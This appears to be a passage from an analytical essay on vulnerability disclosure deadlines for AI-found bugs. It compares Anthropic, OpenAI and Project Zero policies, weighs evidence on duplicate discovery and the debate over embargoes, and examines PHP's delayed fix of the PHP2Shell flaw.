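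A shorter deadline makes users safer only if maintainers can meet it. Suppose that maintainers receive reports of 20 bugs each day and fix five of them after 14 days, ten after 60 days and five after 180 days.

| Deadline | Secret and unfixed | Public and unfixed | Total unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1,120 | 450 | 1,570 |
| 30 days, with repairs no faster | 520 | 1,050 | 1,570 |
| 30 days, if the 60-day repairs now take 30 | 520 | 750 | 1,270 |

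In the second row, the shorter deadline moves 600 bugs from a secret list, which someone would have to steal, to a public one. The total falls only in the third row, where the maintainers work faster.

Anthropic's figures are closer to the second row. The company has been reporting about 21 bugs a day but learning of about three patches a day. If that continued under a strict 30-day deadline, up to 18 bugs a day could become public without a known fix. The number of real, unpatched bugs would be lower, since some reports are wrong and some fixes go unannounced.

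Deadlines also normally start when the maintainer receives the report, so they don't cover confirmed bugs waiting in a developer's queue. A bug that waits 60 days to be sent and then has a 30-day deadline stays secret for 90 days. Anthropic has a good reason to send reports at a pace maintainers can manage, but this means some bugs wait before any deadline applies. To limit its own collection of unpatched bugs, Anthropic would have to start each deadline on the day it confirmed the bug.

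### What the policies promise

Google's Project Zero did much to make 90 days the usual deadline. The table gives its rule as of July 2025, when it began naming affected products early.

| Policy | Deadline for an unfixed bug | Extension | Technical details after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports sent before 2027 | 90 days | 14 days | 45 days later |
| Anthropic, reports sent from January 1, 2027 | 30 days if critical or high severity, otherwise 45 | 14 days | 30 days later |
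| OpenAI | None fixed | Not applicable | None fixed |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 14 days | 30 days later, if the vendor meets the deadline |

Anthropic grants its extension on request when the maintainer is making progress. If attackers are already using a bug, the deadline drops to seven days, which can be extended by another seven. Anthropic may also adjust the deadline when a fix is exceptionally complex or when the same mistake affects many projects.

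When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. Since Claude rates far more bugs high or critical than maintainers do, many reports that begin with a 30-day deadline may end up with 45 days. Accepting the maintainer's rating is sensible because maintainers usually know better how people use their software, but it also lets a maintainer gain 15 days by choosing a lower rating.

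The change of policy will cause deadlines to overlap in February and March 2027. Reports sent in November and December 2026 reach their 90-day deadlines between the end of January and the end of March. Serious bugs reported in January and February reach their 30-day deadlines in the same period. A project that receives serious reports at a steady rate would therefore face about twice its usual number of deadlines in those two months.

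OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's permission to publish, but reserves the right to publish without it in several circumstances, for example if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the bug, if the vendor can't be reached, or if the vendor hasn't acted with appropriate diligence. OpenAI decides whether these conditions apply, so a vendor can't tell how long it has to fix a bug. The policy suits bugs that are hard to fix, but it doesn't limit how many bug reports OpenAI can keep secret, and a vendor that keeps replying without fixing a bug could keep it secret for years. Jailbreaks could also stay secret for years if there is no clear date for a fix.

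PHP2Shell shows how differently these policies could treat the same bug. PHP's developers fixed it in 71 days, within a 90-day deadline. Under Anthropic's new policy, a flaw reported on August 11 would have had a deadline of September 10, or September 24 with the extension, still 27 days before the fix. To wait for the fix, Anthropic would have had to use its exception for complex repairs. It probably would have, but then the 30-day rule would apply mainly to bugs that are easier to fix.

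The extra wait before publishing technical details gives users time to install a patch. For PHP, 30 days would not have been enough, since more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched after 29 days, according to an estimate Cybernews took from the internet-scanning company Censys. The estimate is rough. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* points out that a server can receive the fix without its version number changing, and that 62 percent of the PHP servers Censys checks don't show a version at all. Anthropic allows itself a longer wait when a patch is hard to install or the software is unusually common. However, some owners will never update, so a developer that waited for all of them would never publish the details.

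### Whether Anthropic has met its own deadlines

In June 2026, Garrity found that Anthropic had not disclosed ten bugs on its ledger that were past the 90-day deadline. Another 168 would reach the deadline within 30 days. The ledger had listed the same 27 fixed bugs since its launch nearly three weeks earlier. Garrity wrote that the next month would show whether Anthropic meant to follow its policy.

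He also thought the policy contradicted itself. Anthropic promised in it to share details after 90 days or once a patch came out, whichever was sooner, but elsewhere said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two statements are consistent if the first publication is only a summary, but the policy doesn't define a summary. The 2027 version keeps both statements and shortens the periods.

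Anthropic has updated the ledger many times since then, but at least one entry appeared 11 weeks late. Anthropic told the maintainers of OpenSC about a bug on March 3, and they released a patch that month. The 90 days ended on June 1, but Anthropic didn't reveal the entry until August 17.

The dashboard doesn't count overdue bugs, so it is harder to tell how many others are late. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by May 22, and the 90-day deadline had passed for all of them by August 20, or by September 3 with the extension. On November 2, Anthropic knew of 629 patches across all its reports, including later ones, so at least 967 of the early reports had no known patch after their normal deadline. Anthropic may have published some of these, withdrawn others or given the maintainers more time.

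Outsiders can't easily work out the number because an unrevealed entry on the ledger doesn't show when the maintainer received the report, which is when the 90 days began. The dashboard lists 95 of the 230 CVE identifiers issued for its findings. Anthropic says the rest belong to bugs that are still in their disclosure period or whose entries the issuing body hasn't published.

Keeping bugs secret past the disclosure deadline could be good for users, because publishing hundreds of unfixed bugs at once would help attackers more than defenders. But maintainers have less reason to hurry when they see deadlines pass without consequence, and the developer holds more unpatched bug reports than its policy implies. Anthropic could publish a monthly count of overdue bugs and the reason for each delay without naming any project.

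### How often someone else finds the same bug

In 2017, two studies tried to measure how often separate people find the same bug, and their estimates were far apart.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, used records of more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016 to measure how often other people found and disclosed the same bugs. In a typical collection, about 5.7 percent of the bugs became public this way within a year, and under 1 percent within 90 days.

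In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate reports in a set of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities from the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that at least two people independently discovered 15 to 20 percent of these vulnerabilities within a year. For Android alone, the figure reached 20 percent within 90 days.

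The figures differ partly because the studies examined different kinds of bugs. The private group kept bugs that were useful for attacks, which were probably harder to find than most. Ablon and Bogart also couldn't count attackers who found the same bugs and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues studied popular programs that many researchers search with similar tools, often for bounties, so duplicates were more likely. The RAND figure is probably the better guide for rare, difficult bugs, and Herr and colleagues' higher figure is probably better for bugs that standard tools can find.

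AI models are now among those tools. Most of the newer evidence comes from maintainers in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a public Openwall mailing list in April and May 2026. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, said the project had received more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs. Clemens Lang of Red Hat said separate groups using AI models were reporting the same bug while it was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman said the Linux kernel team received duplicates within the few days it took to merge a fix.

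Calif and OpenAI reported the PHP flaw at the same time, which is further evidence that separate groups can find the same bug. Garrity also describes an OpenSSL flaw that Aisle found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it.

A company posting as ROI AI, from a sales address, doubted that duplicates were common. It had reported about a dozen bugs to one large project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that many maintainers probably no longer bother to answer bad AI-generated reports, so the lack of such replies proves little. He is right, but the maintainers in the discussion also gave impressions, without counts or time periods.

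If a developer held 1,800 reports for 90 days each, other people would find fewer than 18 of the bugs at RAND's rate and about 360 at the Android rate. They would find 600 if Bagnall's figure of one third applied and every duplicate appeared within 90 days. A 30-day deadline would prevent only some of this overlap, because many AI-found duplicates seem to arrive in the first few days.

These all estimate how often anyone finds the same bug, and many of those people are honest. A duplicate report does little harm by itself, though it creates another copy to protect. The figure that matters most for an embargo is how often the second finder is an attacker who tells nobody, and it cannot be determined from the 2017 studies or the maintainers' accounts.

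### The argument for dropping embargoes on AI-found bugs

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, started the discussion on April 28. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a bug that an AI model had found, and to stop keeping such bugs secret. By late May, Bachmeyer had turned this idea into a recommendation that maintainers refuse embargoes on AI-found bugs and fix them in public. He argued that maintainers can't know who else has used the same model and kept the result, and that working in secret can make a repair take longer.

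Stanley said embargoes had become hard to keep. His projects already limited them to 90 days, but so many reports were arriving that people were breaking embargoes by accident. Developers were also giving embargoed details to public AI services to get help writing the fixes. If he published reports on arrival, many more people could help with the repairs.

The kernel developers adopted a similar rule. On May 17, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes his complaint that people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, and that maintainers spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that a fix already existed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, he pointed readers to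 new instructions for handling these reports.

Those instructions, in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, require anyone who finds a bug with AI help to treat it as public. The finder must not publish a reproducer (code or steps that trigger the bug) but can offer to send it to maintainers privately. This withholds one of the parts of the report most useful to an attacker while letting more people work on the fix. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, thought the developers of three widely used DNS servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, seemed to agree with the kernel team.

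For kernel bugs that are still secret, the team prefers to release a fix as soon as it is ready. It will wait up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only so that companies can test and distribute the fix. Because this period starts when the fix is ready, it puts no pressure on anyone to write one. Anthropic counts from the day it sends the report, which does create that pressure, but its deadline can pass before a fix exists.

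Stanley's colleagues gave several reasons to keep embargoes. They said that some business contracts bar an AI company from letting one customer's prompts influence answers to another, and that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than Stanley's 90-day limit. They also argued that models are slow and expensive, so anybody could find a bug with one only in the sense that anybody could find any bug with enough time and money. Stanley wasn't sure the contracts or the six-month delay could be relied on. Several groups reported the same kernel bug on the same day, which weakens the argument about cost.

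ROI AI argued that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while public ones put them under pressure and help attackers. Volunteers who already have more reports than they can read might well need that time. Bagnall said that AI models make it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, so it has become more important for everyone to receive the fix at the same time. He added that some programs update themselves, while others need engineers to plan every upgrade, so one rule may not suit all of them.

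Suppose a maintainer could fix a bug in Foldermill, the invented document library, in five days if the report were public, or in 40 days under embargo. Publishing the report gives attackers five days to exploit the bug. Under embargo, an attacker who finds the bug at a random moment has 20 days on average before the fix. Measured only by the number of days when at least one attacker knows about the bug, the embargo is better if the chance of an attacker finding it during those 40 days is below 25 percent. The true threshold is probably higher, because publication reveals the bug to every attacker rather than just the one who finds it.

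By that reasoning, even Samba's high duplicate rate wouldn't justify publishing every AI-found bug on arrival, since all the second finders Bagnall knows of reported their bugs. But maintainers can often avoid choosing between secrecy and immediate publication by fixing the bug within days. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, removes unnecessary details from the description of a fix, merges the fix and releases the new version at once. He believes that embargoes "now play against security". He is probably right about simple bugs in programs that update themselves, because secrecy would only delay the fix. But publishing on arrival would expose users for much longer if a bug takes weeks to repair and affects many distributors.

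Stanley was writing about public AI services, but fewer people can repeat a search that Anthropic ran with Mythos Preview while the model was restricted. Tarreau doubts that this gives much protection, because a determined researcher could get the same result more slowly by running a small model several times. TechSpot reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities, which suggests that a restricted model's advantage may not last long.

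### What PHP's two-year delay cost

PHP's developers made little progress on one of the PHP2Shell flaws for most of two years. In 2024 the PHP Foundation commissioned an outside security audit. According to @IT, a developer working on the audit's findings noticed that something could go wrong when PHP ran out of memory. Nobody had found a way to exploit this, so the team gave priority to clearer problems.

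The repair was also risky. Some possible fixes could have broken existing websites or made them easier to crash, and others required changes to extensions that outside developers maintained. The security team sought agreement among the developers but couldn't settle on one approach. ABC Color reports that work stopped and restarted repeatedly over months. The Foundation has since called this a structural failure in how it made decisions and used its resources.

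Meanwhile, AI models made the flaw much easier to exploit, even though the code had not changed. Researchers at the security company Wiz told Help Net Security that the underlying flaws had existed for decades, and that building a working attack had been close to the limit of what people could manage. By 2026, a bug that had seemed safe to postpone fixing in 2024 could let a stranger take over a web server.

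No outside finder had set a deadline in 2024, because a PHP developer found the weakness. A strict public deadline might have made things worse, since attackers would have learned of the weakness before anyone knew how to fix it safely. An internal deadline would have been much less risky. For example, if the developers had not agreed on a fix after 90 days, the project's leaders could have chosen one. PHP is now making a similar change by allowing majority votes and involving its leadership earlier in difficult cases.

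Once the August reports showed that the flaw was dangerous, the team fixed it in just over two months. This suggests that much of the earlier delay came from indecision, although the comparison isn't entirely fair to the 2024 team, because by 2026 the Foundation had a larger security team and AI tools to check reports. It was still small, with one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware. Since July it had dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

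The delay turned what might have been a routine update into an emergency, and a leak then made it worse. Censys initially counted about 45.7 million vulnerable installations. The known damage is smaller than one would expect from that count, and ITPro found some experts who thought the threat was overblown because the attack was difficult to carry out on real servers. An ordinary update in 2024 would have given many websites the fix before anyone knew how to exploit the flaw. It would have helped less with owners who rarely update, and when the emergency came, nearly 73 percent of installations were running versions that PHP no longer supported.
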